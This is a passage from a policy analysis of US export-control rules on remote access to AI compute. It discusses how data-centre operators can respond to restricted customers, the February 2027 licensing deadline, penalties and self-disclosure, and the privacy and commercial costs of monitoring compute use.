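| The customer will not answer, or its documents conflict | Suspend the account, then end the contract |
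| Restricted use was already over the threshold | Stop the excess, keep the records, and take legal advice about disclosure |

The operator should start with a limit it can reverse. It can temporarily block new machines while the existing ones keep running, and if it has to suspend the whole account, it can keep the customer's data for a few weeks while the customer appeals. A shutdown may only set a training run back to its last saved copy, but it could hurt innocent people if hospitals rely on the customer's service.

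Ending a contract can affect a very large amount of computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre terminated the company's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. That is enough to power nearly 7,000 eight-chip servers at about 10 kilowatts each, before allowing for cooling. The report does not give the landlord's reasons, so the termination is not evidence that Megaspeed broke the law. A provider that ends such a contract should ask where any customer-owned chips will go next, because moving them creates another opportunity to divert them.

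A licence allows the operator to keep a restricted customer it has identified. It is a poor remedy when the operator doesn't know who the customer is, because the application has to explain who will use the compute. The new data-centre control normally allows none of the general exceptions that can exempt exporters from applying.

### The deadline of 17 February 2027

The 90-day period for existing rentals is short even for an operator that acts quickly. Under its procedures, BIS can take up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and some delays, such as waiting for the applicant's answers, do not count towards that limit. An operator that applied on 1 December would have 78 days before its deadline. It should therefore prepare to reduce the customer's capacity in February, and warn the customer now.

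It is also unclear which data centres need to apply. The clause refers to those providing a "significant volume of compute power", a phrase that the rule does not define, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out. Jones Day reads it as the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. This is probably right, because a second, unstated threshold would make the first almost useless.

The consequence of missing the deadline is equally vague. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that continues without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than paying a fine. But the grace period concerns services that existed before publication, and BIS separately treats a change to a prohibited use as an unlicensed transfer. An operator that enlarges a restricted customer's allocation in January therefore cannot assume that the grace period protects it.

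### Penalties and self-disclosure

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Administrative penalties don't require wilfulness, and the maximum is about $374,000 (as adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also ban a company from receiving US exports, which could be worse than any fine for a cloud provider that depends on Nvidia.

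The value of the transaction is hard to determine when no hardware moves. If it is the price of the hardware, 1,000 H100s at a hypothetical $300,000 per eight-chip server cost $37.5 million, and the maximum penalty would be $75 million. If it is the price of the rental, a year's use at $2 per chip-hour costs about $17.5 million, and the maximum would be about $35 million. An operator would presumably argue for the lower figure.

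A company that finds a past violation can report it to BIS in a voluntary self-disclosure. BIS's penalty guidelines generally halve the starting point for the fine if the company does so, and they treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. However, export law forbids a company to use or service goods that it knows are connected with a violation, so an operator that reports its own chips may need BIS's permission to keep running them. Disclosure also means admitting facts that could matter in a dispute with the operator's lenders or customers.

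For operators that have had a majority Chinese tenant since 2024, whether to disclose depends largely on whether they accept BIS's reading of its 2023 rule. An operator that accepts it should probably disclose, while one with a serious legal argument that it did nothing wrong may prefer to record its reasoning and make future use comply with the rule. Either way, it should keep the old contracts and usage logs, because they are the evidence for both any charge and its defence.

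The Super Micro and Texas prosecutions concern hardware allegedly or admittedly shipped abroad, so they offer little guidance on penalties for renting out compute. Megaspeed does rent out compute, but it remains under investigation, with no public charges. Microsoft's April 2023 settlement with the US Treasury and Commerce departments is a better precedent. Microsoft, which reported the violations itself, paid more than $3.3 million over software and services that reached sanctioned customers and places such as Crimea, partly because it lacked complete information about its resellers' customers. Although the case did not involve AI chips, it shows that US authorities will penalise a technology company that sells through intermediaries without learning enough about the final customer.

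The remote-access rule is too new to judge by its enforcement record. Holland & Knight advises companies throughout the AI supply chain to prepare for possible inquiries. Enforcement may also bring a legal challenge, since the first provider to face a large fine would have a strong reason to contest BIS's authority to make the rule.

### The costs of checking

Monitoring intrudes on customers even if nobody reads their data. The number of chips a developer uses and the hours they run can reveal to a competitor that a new model is coming. Logins identify individual employees, and in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation limits how a provider may use that information. Heim and colleagues answer that providers already hold most of the necessary data, and that oversight can focus on the few customers who use very large amounts of compute. This answer is good for chip-hours and bills but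 weaker for login histories, because a customer that accepted their collection for security may not have agreed to their use in a government inquiry. Providers can limit the harm by deleting old records on a schedule and restricting access to a small compliance team.

Fleet Intelligence raises a commercial version of the same worry. A neocloud has to run software that can send details of its hardware to Nvidia, its main supplier, which could learn how busy the chips are before negotiating the next sale. Nvidia says the software is read-only and that customers manage the telemetry, and it has published the agent's code for others to inspect. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user when use of the software was mostly voluntary. It is less clear how much choice neoclouds will have now that the software is compulsory.

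Compliance costs small providers a larger share of their revenue. At a hypothetical salary of $150,000 a year, one compliance employee would take about 9% of the revenue of a provider renting out 100 H100s at $2 an hour, while five would take about 0.4% of the revenue of a provider with 10,000. The smaller company has an easier task because it cannot reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with its own chips unless it links them to another site. It mainly has to know whether restricted companies use most of its capacity. A shared auditor or a standard questionnaire could reduce its costs further, but its suppliers would have to accept them.

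Honest customers also face delays and refusals. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed his company's screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said that additional safeguards were good for weeding out bad buyers and that his company would use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. Since his complaint is about repeated checks, suppliers could address it by accepting a recent inspection by someone else and asking only what has changed. Refused customers also need a reason and a way to appeal, or the next provider may refuse them because of the first one's mistake.

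Customers may also leave for a provider that asks fewer questions. Because of this risk, Heim and colleagues said that their scheme's success depended on many countries adopting it. The November rule reduces the risk by covering US chips in every foreign country, so a provider in Brazil has the same duty as one in Japan. A customer that wants the same chips without the checks has to find a foreign provider willing to break the law, or rent in the United States, where the rule does not apply. Renting in the United States is much easier, so the risk of customers leaving is a weak justification for the lack of a duty on US data centres.

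Other customers may turn to non-US chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* notes that many Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia's products for their performance and reliability, despite having domestic suppliers. Supporters of the controls can reply that the policy is meant to force restricted companies onto slower or less reliable substitutes, which is a convincing argument for the next year or two. Over a longer period, the lost rentals give Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money to improve, as Egan and Heim warned in 2023. The United States also loses information, because BIS can require a Malaysian operator using Nvidia chips to identify its tenants but has no comparable power over a Chinese company running Huawei chips in its own building.
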